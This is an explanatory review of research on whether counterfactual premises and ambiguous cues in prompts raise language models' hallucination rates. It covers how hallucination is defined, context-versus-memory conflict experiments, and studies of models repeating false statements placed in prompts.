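# Whether counterfactual statements and ambiguous cues in prompts raise hallucination rates in language models, and why

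## What counts as a hallucination when the prompt departs from the facts?

In research on language models, a hallucination is a fluent, plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the model's input. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hallucinate even on plain questions, but they seem especially likely to do so when a prompt states something contrary to fact or leaves unclear who or what it is about. To test whether such prompts raise the error rate, researchers must first decide which answers are errors, which is hard when the prompt itself departs from the facts.

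### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of "The capital of Hungary is", which a model will probably continue with "Budapest". Nothing in this loop checks the answer against the world, so a model is accurate to the extent that true continuations are also probable. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, points out that factual accuracy is not the explicit goal of the procedure.

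The probabilities come from training. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes its stages. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and its errors drive small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. It learns grammar and most of its facts at this stage. A model that has had only pre-training (a base model) only continues text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on pairs of instructions and good responses, then have people rank alternative answers and reward the model for producing the kind that people prefer.

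Every answer draws on two sources. Parametric memory is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights. The context is everything in the prompt, including the question, any attached document, earlier turns of the conversation and the developer's instructions. The two usually agree, but in a context-memory conflict they support different answers. One suspected cause of errors in these conflicts is training co-occurrence, meaning how often words, names or facts appeared together in the training text. For example, "Poland" and "capital" will have appeared near "Warsaw" many times, and a single sentence in the prompt that names a different capital has to outweigh that association.

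### London or Warsaw?

Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination. A factual hallucination is an answer that is false about the real world; their example is a response that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination is an answer that contradicts the context or has no support in it. Their example is a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountains of central Africa when the supplied passage puts it in the Great Lakes region. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) also counts output that ignores the context as a faithfulness hallucination. Belikova and Rykov (2026) observe in *Mycelium* that a statement can be true but unsupported by the context, or supported by the context but false, so neither kind of hallucination implies the other.

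A prompt might read, "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" The answer "London" is false, and the answer "Warsaw" contradicts the only information in the prompt, so each is a hallucination under one of the two criteria.

The prompt is a slightly modified version of one in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023). They paired each of 248 countries with every wrong capital. They call the task ambiguous and count how often a model answers with the real capital and how often with the wrong one, but treat neither answer as a mistake. A model's context-following rate is the share of conflict prompts on which it gives the answer stated in the context, and a high or low rate is neither good nor bad by itself.

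Whether a model should follow a prompt that contradicts its training data depends on the task. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested the same false sentence and question under two instructions, one to answer only from the document and one to use the model's own knowledge. The right answer changes with the instruction. Both situations arise in ordinary use. Fouilhé and colleagues mention a model whose training data ended while Argentina were still football world champions. A user who adds that Spain won the 2026 final wants the model to use that information, while a user whose prompt contains a falsehood planted by somebody else wants the model to rely on its own knowledge.

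*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) proposes a single definition to cover these cases. An evaluator has to specify a reference world $W$ (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy $P$ (which source wins when sources disagree). Together these determine whether each claim $c$ made in reply to a prompt $x$ is true, false or unknown, written $T_{W,P}(x,c)$. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. If a prompt makes London the capital of Poland, answering "Warsaw" is a hallucination when the policy is that the prompt overrides everything, while answering "London" is one when real-world facts override the prompt.

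Their opening example has the same structure. A passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, someone asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher working on general question answering might not. The definition requires people to state which policy they used, but it doesn't settle which policy is right.

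### The prompts in question

Research on departures from fact and on ambiguity uses several kinds of prompt, and the right behaviour differs from one to the next.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Right behaviour | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual premise | "Suppose the capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" | Accept the premise: London | Warsaw |
| Changed rule in a familiar task | "A farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage over a river. The boat holds all of them. How many crossings?" | One | Seven, as in the classic puzzle |
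| Generic descriptor | "Name a famous singer who died before 1930." | A singer who fits the date, such as Enrico Caruso | A better-known singer from a later period |
| Ambiguous name | "Where did Michael Jordan study?" | Ask which one, or cover both the basketball player and the computer scientist | One man's details with no mention of the other, or a mixture |
| Stray cue | "Tom is wearing a green scarf. What did Tom have for lunch?" | Point out that the prompt doesn't settle it | "A salad" |
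| False premise | "In which year did Edison invent the telephone?" | Correct the user: it was Alexander Graham Bell | A year |

The same statement can be a counterfactual premise or a false premise, depending on whether the user is supposing it or believes it. Someone who writes "suppose" wants the model to accept the premise, while someone who is mistaken needs to be corrected. A bare "The capital of Poland is London" doesn't show whether the user is supposing or mistaken, so responses to the Poland prompt are hard to score.

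A generic descriptor is a common phrase, such as "famous singer", that fits many people but is strongly associated with a few. The phrase may outweigh the condition attached to it, an effect called knowledge overshadowing. Ambiguous names and stray cues are both ambiguous cues, which are words in the prompt that allow more than one reading. A model misled by a stray cue or a false premise gives part of the prompt too much weight. Models are usually criticized for giving the prompt too little weight when it contains a counterfactual premise, a changed rule or a generic descriptor.

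### One word, several measurements

How much the choice of criterion matters is clear from Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They collected 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, had a person label each for factual correctness, and then had language models act as judges under different instructions. For the 300 answers written by the model Mistral-7B, the human labeller found hallucinations in 51 percent. The judge GPT-5.4 marked 99 percent as hallucinated under an instruction to flag whatever the short reference answer didn't support, and 59 percent under an instruction to flag contradictions and false claims. The answers were identical. Most of the extra flags fell on true details that the reference happened to leave out. (Faithfulness here means faithfulness to a benchmark's answer key, which the answering model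 never saw, so the case is not quite that of a prompt with a document in it.)

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) apply the reference-world definition in *HalluWorld*. They built small grid-shaped game worlds, chess positions and records of work at a computer's command line, so that a program can determine what is true at each point and score the answers. Under their explicit rules, if a signpost in the game contradicts what the player has observed, the observation counts as true. Some questions can't be answered from the evidence, and a confident guess on these counts as a hallucination because the only correct reply is that one can't tell. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hallucinated on 0.1 percent of such questions in the grid worlds and 23.1 percent in the command-line records, while its rate for facts in plain view stayed below 1 percent in both, so a single overall rate would hide where it fails.

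*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well models detect hate speech as language changes, uses "counterfactual" and "hallucination" in different senses. A counterfactual in the study is a sentence in which a newly coined word such as "doomscrolling" replaces an older one without changing the meaning, rather than a statement contrary to fact. A hallucination is a failure to follow the instruction to answer "respectful" or "toxic", so any other output counts, including a bare repetition of the instruction. Huang and colleagues class a departure from the user's instruction as a faithfulness hallucination. The 2025 definition by Liu and colleagues treats it as separate from hallucination, because a model can have its facts right and still ignore the request.

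Other definitions depend on how confidently the model answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) counts only confident errors as hallucinations, so a wrong answer that honestly expresses uncertainty does not qualify. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, scores cautious answers as no hallucination and separates hallucination (an unsupported claim about the real world) from other incorrect output. A model that became more cautious when given odd prompts would score better on these two measures, but worse on any measure that counted everything except the expected answer as a failure.

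### What it takes to show that wording raises the rate

To show that counterfactual prompts raise the hallucination rate, a study must compare them with matched prompts that lack the counterfactual or ambiguous element. *Hatevolution* uses pairs of original and edited sentences, but its main measure counts only the pairs in which a model follows the instruction on the original sentence and fails on the edited one. It leaves out pairs in which the reverse happens. An appendix adds the rate of failure on either sentence, which exceeds 10 percent for some models. *Hatevolution* attributes these failures mostly to the edited sentences.

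The study's own figures do not support this. The failure rate on the original sentences is the rate of failure on either version minus the rate of failure on the edited version alone. For the small model mT0-small, that is 34.7 minus 4.4, or 30.3 percent, compared with 28.2 percent on the edited sentences. For FLAN-Alpaca-large, it is 22.7 percent compared with 25.3. Across all 14 models that generate text, the differences average almost zero. The new words made models change their verdict, sometimes in more than a tenth of cases, but there is no sign that they made models worse at following the instruction.

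To measure the effect of a false statement, a study needs to compare it with a similar true statement, because extra text can raise the hallucination rate even when it is accurate. On one grid-world level in *HalluWorld*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated on 28.4 percent of questions with no notice board in the scene and on 42.0 percent with an accurate one. In the same study's chess test, Liu and colleagues added a one-line record of the position with two pieces swapped, next to a correct picture of the board, and GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3 to 4.0 percent. The comparison condition had no such line, so one can't tell how much of the rise came from the line being wrong.

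Fouilhé and colleagues also found that rewording the question alone could shift the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, so a result from one template is weak evidence about that kind of prompt in general. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes falsehoods that a model produces persistently from plausible inventions that come and go at random, and testing several wordings helps to tell them apart. If hallucinations come from co-occurrence in the training data, they should mainly be of the persistent kind.

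The experimenter must also check that the model knows the fact in question, meaning that it answers correctly when nothing in the prompt interferes. Several small models in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues almost never named a book's real author after reading a false one, but they also named none correctly without the false statement. These models had no correct answer in memory, so their errors don't show that they followed the context over what they knew.

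Finally, a study must decide how to classify replies that give neither of the expected answers. Yu and colleagues report that their models named one of the two expected cities at least 80 percent of the time, so up to 20 percent of replies may have named neither. Jeripity Venkata puts such replies in their own category, then repeats the analysis with them counted on one side and then the other to check whether the conclusion holds.

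A small example shows why the sorting matters. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an experimenter writes 200 pairs of questions on this pattern:

- Counterfactual: "Suppose the capital of Poland is London. Which river runs through the capital of Poland?"
- Control: "A Polish company has its head office in London. Which river runs through the city where the company has its head office?"

The correct answer to both is the Thames. In either case, a model could instead output the Vistula, the river it associates with Poland's capital. An earlier check confirmed that the model has learned about both rivers.

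| Outcome (invented numbers) | Control | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (Thames) | 170 | 120 |
| Memorised answer (Vistula) | 8 | 24 |
| Some other wrong answer | 12 | 36 |
| Refusal or hedge | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

With the counterfactual wording, wrong answers rise from 20 to 60, so the error rate triples from 10 to 30 percent. (Counting refusals and hedges as failures would give 15 and 40 percent.) The wording clearly raised the rate, but the counts don't show that parametric memory was the cause. Memorised answers make up 40 percent of the wrong answers in both columns, which is what one would expect if the counterfactual simply made the question harder to follow. A paper that reported only their rise from 8 to 24 could make memory look like the cause. If memory had supplied all 40 additional errors, 48 of the 60 wrong answers, or 80 percent, would have been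 the Vistula.

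## Do models accept a single counterfactual statement?

The simplest counterfactual test states a changed fact and then asks for it, so the model only has to repeat what the prompt says. If associations from training generally overpowered the prompt, models should often give the memorised answer even here. They did so fairly often in an influential 2021 experiment, but more recent chat assistants nearly always repeat the stated fact, at least when nothing else in the prompt supports a different answer.

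### Swapped names and fluent falsehoods

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions paired with passages that answer them, replaced every mention of the answer with another name, and checked whether the model's answer changed too. In one example, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917 in the edited passage, but the model still answers Germany when asked whom the US fought in the First World War. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, which served as the control for each item.

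Their measure is a memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the model still gives the original answer and $p_s$ how often it gives the substitute. The main model was Google's T5, which they trained further on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from that training set but only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers did not occur in it. "Memory" in this experiment therefore mostly means answers the model had just practised. On the practised questions the ratio also grew with the model, from under 15 percent at 60 million parameters (individual weights) to at least 50 percent at 11 billion.

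Jeripity Venkata cites the study by Longpre and colleagues as showing that models answered from memory about 47 percent of the time. The study contains no such overall rate, and an average over such different conditions would mean little.

The ratio also leaves out the many replies that match neither answer. The T5 model rarely gave the substitute on more than half of the edited passages, and it gave the original on 20 percent at most. In a sample of 40 of the remaining replies, 47.5 percent were invented answers that were not in the passage. For example, one edited passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", which really means "The Crazy Chicken", and the model answered "the oiled bird". So the swaps raised the error rate, but many of the extra errors were not memorized answers. Some of the rise may also come from clumsy editing, since human graders picked out the intended answer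 in 82 percent of the edited passages, compared with 91 percent of the originals.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result. They first asked each of eight models a question without any evidence and had it explain its answer. Then they picked a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it from scratch. One such passage describes Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace, museums and an entry on the government's website. The model then chose between its earlier answer, the rival and "uncertain". When shown two such passages and none supporting its earlier answer, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7 percent on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, so it took the rival answer about 96 percent of the time. The other seven models' ratios ranged from 1.7 to 15.8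 percent.

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from how coherent the false passage is. Xie and colleagues also tried name swaps on their own models, which often still gave the memorised answer. When "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the US capital and its Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still describes Washington. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same on newer models. When they replaced a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models they tested gave the stated answer more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. On Qwen3-Base-8B, a Chinese open model, the rate rose from 39 to 97 percent.

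Besides coherence, training also affects whether a model follows a passage. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on passages retrieved by a search system, some of which did not contain the answer. A model trained this way learns that ignoring the passage sometimes helps. The memorization ratio rose as the retrieved passages got worse, and adding edited passages to the training data cut it from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. General assistants have not had the training that T5 received in these experiments.

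The 96 percent also includes cases where a model accepted a true answer. Xie and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered wrongly, and for those the rival answer on PopQA was the correct one. ChatGPT had answered 44.4 percent of the questions wrongly before filtering, so a good part of the 96 percent may be models correcting their own mistakes.

### Five assistants and 450 questions

Jeripity Venkata argues that such studies disagree because they put models in different situations, and tests this by asking the same questions in different situations. The 450 questions come from PopQA and are split into three groups of 150 by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views, which range from 27 to 492,490. For each question, a program randomly picked a wrong answer of the right type and stated it as fact. For example, one question is about who directed an obscure film by Gus Trikonis,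 and the false sentence names David Nutter. The table shows the context-following rate, which here is the percentage of replies that repeat the false answer.

| Condition | What the model reads | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | The false sentence, then the question | 99.1 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 84.7 |
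| Reminder | "You said" and the model's earlier answer, then the false sentence and the question | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 80.2 | 70.0 |
| Commitment | The question and the model's own answer as an earlier turn, then a notice that a new source disagrees, the false sentence and the question | 85.1 | 84.0 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 72.5 |
| Document only | An instruction to use only the document, the false sentence, the question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
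| Own knowledge | An instruction to use its own knowledge, a warning that the document may contain errors, the false sentence, the question | 7.6 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 70.8 | 50.6 |

When the false sentence stands alone, four of the five models almost always repeat it. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini do so even on nearly all the questions they answer correctly without it, so a lack of knowledge can't fully explain the result. Without the false sentence, GPT-5.5 answered 279 of the 450 questions (62 percent) correctly and DeepSeek only 40 percent, though the true figures may be somewhat higher because the scoring program could miss correct answers with short surnames. With the false sentence, GPT-5.5 failed to repeat the false answer on just 7 of the 450 questions. Even if all 7 were among the 279 it had answered correctly, it switched to the false answer on 97 percent of those. The same calculation gives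 at least 98 percent for Claude and 94 percent for Gemini.

The commitment condition lowers the rate by about 14 points for Claude and GPT-5.5, and by far more for DeepSeek. A reminder in a single message had hardly any effect on GPT-5.5, so it matters that the answer appears as the model's own earlier turn. Jeripity Venkata describes this as memory competing with the document, which is only partly right because the memorised answer is now also in the prompt. A model that keeps its answer may be drawing on memory or staying consistent with the conversation. The notice that the new source "disagrees" could also make the model less likely to accept it. Some replies that don't follow the false sentence don't give the memorised answer either. DeepSeek gave neither answer 25.5 percent of the time, and its original answer only about 21 percent of the time.

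Instructing the model to use its own knowledge makes the largest difference. These rates are based on 100 of the questions and seem to exclude replies that gave neither answer. The separate figures for the three popularity groups imply that, out of 100 replies, Claude and GPT-5.5 each gave the false answer in 5, Gemini in 6, Llama in 41 and DeepSeek in 63. They also imply that Gemini gave neither answer about half the time, so a low rate of repeating the falsehood doesn't imply a high rate of recalling the truth. DeepSeek and Llama erred in the opposite direction from what co-occurrence would predict, often repeating a sentence that the prompt had told them to disregard.

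### Does it matter how well known the fact is?

If memory competes with the prompt, facts that a model met more often in training should be harder to override. In the commitment condition they were. Claude gave up its answer on 95.3 percent of the least-viewed subjects and 71.7 percent of the most-viewed, GPT-5.5 on 94.6 and 71.0 percent, and Llama on 84.6 and 53.8 percent. Gemini barely changed, from 96.0 to 94.5. (One passage in the paper gives GPT-5.5's rate for famous facts as 94.6 percent, but that figure belongs to the obscure ones.)

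Jeripity Venkata fits a logistic regression, which relates the odds of following the false sentence to the subject's monthly page views $v$:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta \log(v+1).$$

$p$ is the probability that the model follows the sentence. The estimates of $\beta$ lie between −0.38 and −0.50, so each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views lowers the odds by 31 to 40 percent. For Claude, a hundredfold rise in page views cuts the odds about sixfold, which would lower a rate of 95 percent to about 76 percent.

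Page views are a stand-in for how often a fact occurred in training, but they also correlate with whether the model knows the fact, which the regression does not control for. In the reminder condition, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0 percent of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6 percent of those it had got right, while the other models showed no reliable difference. So at least for Llama, some of the popularity effect is probably due to whether the model knew the fact.

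Another problem is that some of the randomly drawn wrong answers were absurd. One sentence made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another gave *Breaking Bad* a director who had died decades before the series. A model could reject these because the dates are impossible, without recalling the right name. Llama was the only model that showed a clear popularity effect even with the statement alone. Some of the 60 false sentences it rejected there were of this kind, though it had known the correct answer for most of the 60. Without those 60 questions, the association between popularity and resistance in the commitment condition falls from 0.34 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but does not disappear.

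*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) summarises experiments in which a fact's tendency to change predicted models' resistance more consistently than its popularity did. The experiments covered facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute, and the models gave up the never-changing facts most readily. This is hard to explain with a simple co-occurrence account, because the training text should pair a never-changing fact with the same answer every time, making it the hardest to dislodge. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when counting edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. But most PopQA questions concern facts that don't change, such as who directed a film, and edits to an entry are a poor measure of whether a particular fact in it has changed.

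### The capital of Poland on 31 open models

Models that only continue a text accept counterfactual statements far less often than the assistants, which accept nearly all of them. When Yu and colleagues gave Pythia-1.4b, a small research model, every pairing of a country with a wrong capital, it answered with the stated city 26 percent of the time and with the real capital 43 percent. The remaining 31 percent of answers named neither, although their general description of the replies implies that at most a fifth would.

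Pythia's training text is public, which made it possible to count how often each name occurs in its 210 million documents. The more often a country occurred, the more often the model gave its real capital instead of the false one in the prompt. The model was also more likely to repeat an obscure false capital, such as Palikir, than a familiar one, such as Beijing. Both results fit the idea that strong associations from training, such as Beijing's with China, make a model less likely to accept a counterfactual statement. However, when Longpre and colleagues substituted people's names, T5 used better-known substitutes more often, at least on questions close to the training set. Perhaps a model can easily produce a famous person's name in many contexts but associates a famous capital with only one country, though neither study tests this.

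Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, plus smaller sets about athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters, company founders and official languages. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation between size and the rate of memorised answers was 0.48 for capitals and 0.53 overall, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly. Model family can matter far more than size. Of two models with 14 billion parameters, Ministral-3 Instruct gave the real capital on about 89 percent of prompts and Qwen3 on about 1 percent.

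A larger model also knows more, so part of the size effect could come from facts that the smaller models never learned. To check, Fouilhé and colleagues removed the false statement and had each model complete sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is" for 2,146 facts. The share of correct completions rose from 13 percent for Pythia-160M to 53 percent for Pythia-12B, and reached 78 percent for a Ministral-3 base model. On capitals and official languages, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 85 percent of the time, so for these facts the false statement conflicted with something the models had learned. The small models knew hardly any book authors or company founders. Because the check compares whole categories, it does not exclude the individual facts that a given model failed to complete. Xie and colleagues did exclude such facts, by starting from each model's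 own answers.

Frequency had this effect in 17 of the 31 models. Most of these models' makers don't publish their training text, so the measure was how often a country's name appears in a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia. Pythia-12B gave the real capital on 10.9 percent of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 74.5 percent of prompts about the most-mentioned tenth. Frequency made no difference for Qwen3-14B, but that model almost never gives the real capital, so its rate could not vary much. Its base version is a better counterexample because it gave the real capital on 21 to 32 percent of prompts in every frequency group, with no upward trend. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's training text, which has 36 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion, may mention even rare countries often enough to remove the effect. Alternatively, the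 general word counts may not match Qwen3's training text.

Post-training had no consistent effect. On capitals, it lowered the rate of memorised answers by 10 points on average in the Qwen3 family. In Ministral-3, it raised the rate by 41 points in the version trained to follow instructions and lowered it by 14 in the version trained to reason at length. These results are weak evidence of how the assistants behave in normal use, because all 31 models received the prompt as raw text, without the markers that separate a user's message from a reply, and could write only ten tokens. Fouilhé and colleagues chose this setup so that every model would read exactly the same words, but it left the reasoning models no room to reason.

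### Small changes that reverse the answer

In the same experiments, irrelevant text changed how often models gave the capital named in the false statement. Placing 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's rate from 29 to 93 percent. The same paragraph lowered the rate by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. True statements about other countries' capitals mostly lowered it. Repeating the false statement once, with no filler, raised the rate to between 85 and 97 percent in every Pythia model in the study. Recency alone can't explain all of this, because moving the false statement to just before the question, after the plant-cell paragraph, lowered Pythia-2.8B's rate from 93 to 41 percent.

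Changing the wording of the question had the largest effect. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and compared five endings, including a question-and-answer format, a plain "The capital of Poland is", and the same words after "I learned that" or "Of course". Qwen3-14B gave the real capital on none of the prompts in the question-and-answer format and on 95.0 percent after "Of course". For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 2.1 to 95.2 percent. The largest difference is 80 points in the paper's abstract but 95 in its full comparison of all 31 models. The older GPT-2 models varied by 7 to 16 points.

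Part of this pattern may be sensible, even though such swings look like instability. "Of course" usually introduces something everybody knows, so a writer who has just read that London is the capital of Poland might well continue, "Of course, the capital of Poland is Warsaw." The question-and-answer format resembles a reading test, where the answer normally comes from the text above. If so, the ending gives a hint about which source to use, which the bare prompt lacks. This explanation does not account for why a paragraph on plant cells should matter.

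A model that appears to follow the context may only be copying a word from it. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London" and compared the probabilities of the two cities. Pythia-160M, the smallest Pythia model they tested, favoured the city named in the prompt on 96 percent of the original prompts and 97 percent of the negated ones, so it was copying the name whether or not the statement was negated. In Pythia-12B the rate fell from 51 to 9 percent, so the larger model did respond to the "not". With the plant-cell paragraph in between, however, Pythia-12B still favoured the negated city on 26 percent of prompts.

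### Acceptance or gullibility?

How well the assistants did in the 450-question test depends on whether their answers are judged by factual accuracy or by faithfulness to the prompt. GPT-5.5 failed to give the right answer to 38 percent of the questions when it saw only the question. When one false sentence came first, it repeated the falsehood on 98.4 percent. The single counterfactual statement therefore raised its factual error rate from 38 percent to at least 98 percent, although fewer than 2 percent of its answers were unfaithful to the prompt.

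By either standard, the result counts against a general tendency in these assistants to favor memory over the prompt, because one unsupported sentence makes them drop a correct answer more than nine times out of ten. Claude and GPT-5.5 still have the correct answer in memory, since they seldom repeat the falsehood when told to rely on what they know. Following the prompt looks like a default that an instruction can switch off. Augenstein adds that tests with invented conflicts exaggerate how often models ignore their context. Documents retrieved by a search system for real questions seldom contradict what the model has learned, and models ignore them less often.

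However, none of the prompts contains "suppose" or "imagine", so these experiments can't show whether a model that repeats "David Nutter" is accepting a stipulation or trusting a claim from an unknown source over a well-established fact. A model that can distinguish the two should at least point out the error when a document seems sincere but is wrong.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models mention that a document conflicts with what they know. It used 86 professional-level questions in psychology, economics and health that each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time without help, which removes most of the doubt about whether they knew the facts. Another model wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer, and the five models then had to pick an answer and justify it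 in a few sentences. They usually picked the document's answer, though the GPT and Claude models kept the correct one more often than the others. Across these questions and two older benchmarks, only about a third of the responses to false documents mentioned a problem. Gemini and the two open models noted the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning text than in their justifications, so a user who sees only the reply may miss it.

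Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in requests for practical work, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible falsehoods but only about a quarter of the most plausible. They gave far fewer such warnings about documents with correct content, so they were responding to the falsehoods and not just to the presence of a document. This is evidence against the idea that models treat whatever the prompt states as a stipulation, since they would then have no reason to flag the crude falsehoods. They seem to check the text loosely against their stored knowledge and miss most plausible errors, which can fairly be called gullibility when the documents are offered as fact.

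It is still unclear whether models accept a one-line counterfactual statement followed by a question. Rerunning the 450 questions with three versions of each statement would help: one that begins with "suppose", one that asserts the falsehood flatly, and one that denies it, as in the "not London" prompt. A model that distinguishes these versions should repeat the stated answer after "suppose", correct or at least question the flat assertion, and never give the answer that the prompt denied.

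## Can models reason onward from a counterfactual statement?

In the single-statement tests, a model could succeed by copying a word from the prompt. A question like "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" is harder because the prompt doesn't say which city the tower is in. Models do worse on such questions than on comparable questions about the real world, but estimates range from a drop of a few percentage points to accuracy no better than guessing. Part of the drop comes from the material being unfamiliar rather than from its contradicting what the model has learned.

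### One fact changes and the rest stay

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use the Eiffel Tower question to divide the task into two steps. The model has to override its stored fact that Paris is in France. It also has to retrieve another stored fact, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and combine it with the premise. A model that ignores the premise answers "France". A model can also over-apply the premise by naming the country in the prompt even when the premise is irrelevant. For example, it answers "Canada" when asked where the Eiffel Tower would be if New York were in Canada, although the correct answer is still France.

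The Eiffel Tower question is a poor test by itself, because a model that always repeats the country in the premise gets it right. The question about New York can be used to detect this. Another of their examples, "If Paris was in Spain, what language would be spoken in Paris?", also works, because the model has to supply the word "Spanish" from memory.

These questions also assume that everything except the stated fact stays as it is. Eiffel's company built the tower for an 1889 French exhibition, which would hardly have been held in an Italian city, so "There would be no Eiffel Tower" is a defensible answer. Most readers will understand which answer is intended, but with stranger premises the intended answer is easier to dispute.

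In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) had earlier tried to test whether models understand a counterfactual or only react to its words. They gave five models text such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with" and compared the probabilities of "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. GPT-3, the strongest of the five, gave words like "cabbages" the higher probability in 71.3 percent of such sentences, compared with 2.5 percent when the text began with a factual statement like "Because cats are carnivores".

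The preference for "cabbages" may not show understanding, because the word "vegetarians" probably makes "cabbages" more likely in almost any sentence. Li and colleagues therefore began the second sentence with "In reality", which makes fish the right answer while keeping the word "vegetarians". GPT-3's preference for cabbages dropped to 28.0 percent. GPT-2's fell only from 53.7 to 51.9 percent, and the other three models shifted by less than 10 points, so these four were mostly reacting to "vegetarians". On a smaller set of sentences from a psychology experiment, even GPT-3 dropped only from 68.8 to 56.2 percent.

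Li and colleagues also found that models accepted a counterfactual more readily when they had learned the real fact better. If memory and prompt simply competed, the opposite would happen. One explanation they suggest is that facts common in the training text also appear more often in its hypothetical sentences, so the model has more examples to draw on.

### Rain, deserts and cacti

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, on short chains of cause and effect. Each prompt contained a statement of one causal link and a yes-or-no question about another. The stated link matched the model's existing knowledge, added to it, contradicted it, or was irrelevant to the question.

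| Premise | Statement to assume | Question | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | Excessive rain causes flooding | Does excessive rain cause damage to infrastructure? | 90 to 100 percent |
| Adds something new | Excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | Does excessive rain improve Timmy's health? | 60 to 75 percent |
| Contradicts memory | Excessive rain causes deserts to expand | Does excessive rain promote cactus growth? | Near 50 percent |
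| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does excessive rain lead to flooding? | High, and almost 100 percent for GPT-5 |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so the contradictory premises seem to have left the models unable to do better than chance. Always answering no would also score 50 percent on a balanced set, though Yamin and colleagues describe answers that switch between the stored fact and the premise. Accuracy in the second row was also well below the first, even though nothing in a model's memory rules out a boy who eats vegetables when it rains.

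The prompt opens with "Assume that" and introduces the question with "Given this statement", which makes it fairly clear that the model should suppose the premise. The rest is less clear. The question is whether one event "logically" causes another, and the model is told to feel free to extrapolate beyond the context, which could invite it to use ordinary knowledge about rain. A second version of the prompt, which calls for step-by-step reasoning, omits "Given this statement".

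Some of the expected answers are also debatable. Someone who accepts that heavy rain spreads deserts might still think heavy rain rots cacti, and answer no. A language model generated the chains of events, partly in response to a request for effects that are the opposite of what they should be, such as cancer leading to a longer life. Yamin and colleagues compare the models' accuracy with chance but not with human readers' accuracy, so we can't tell how many of the "errors" people would also make.

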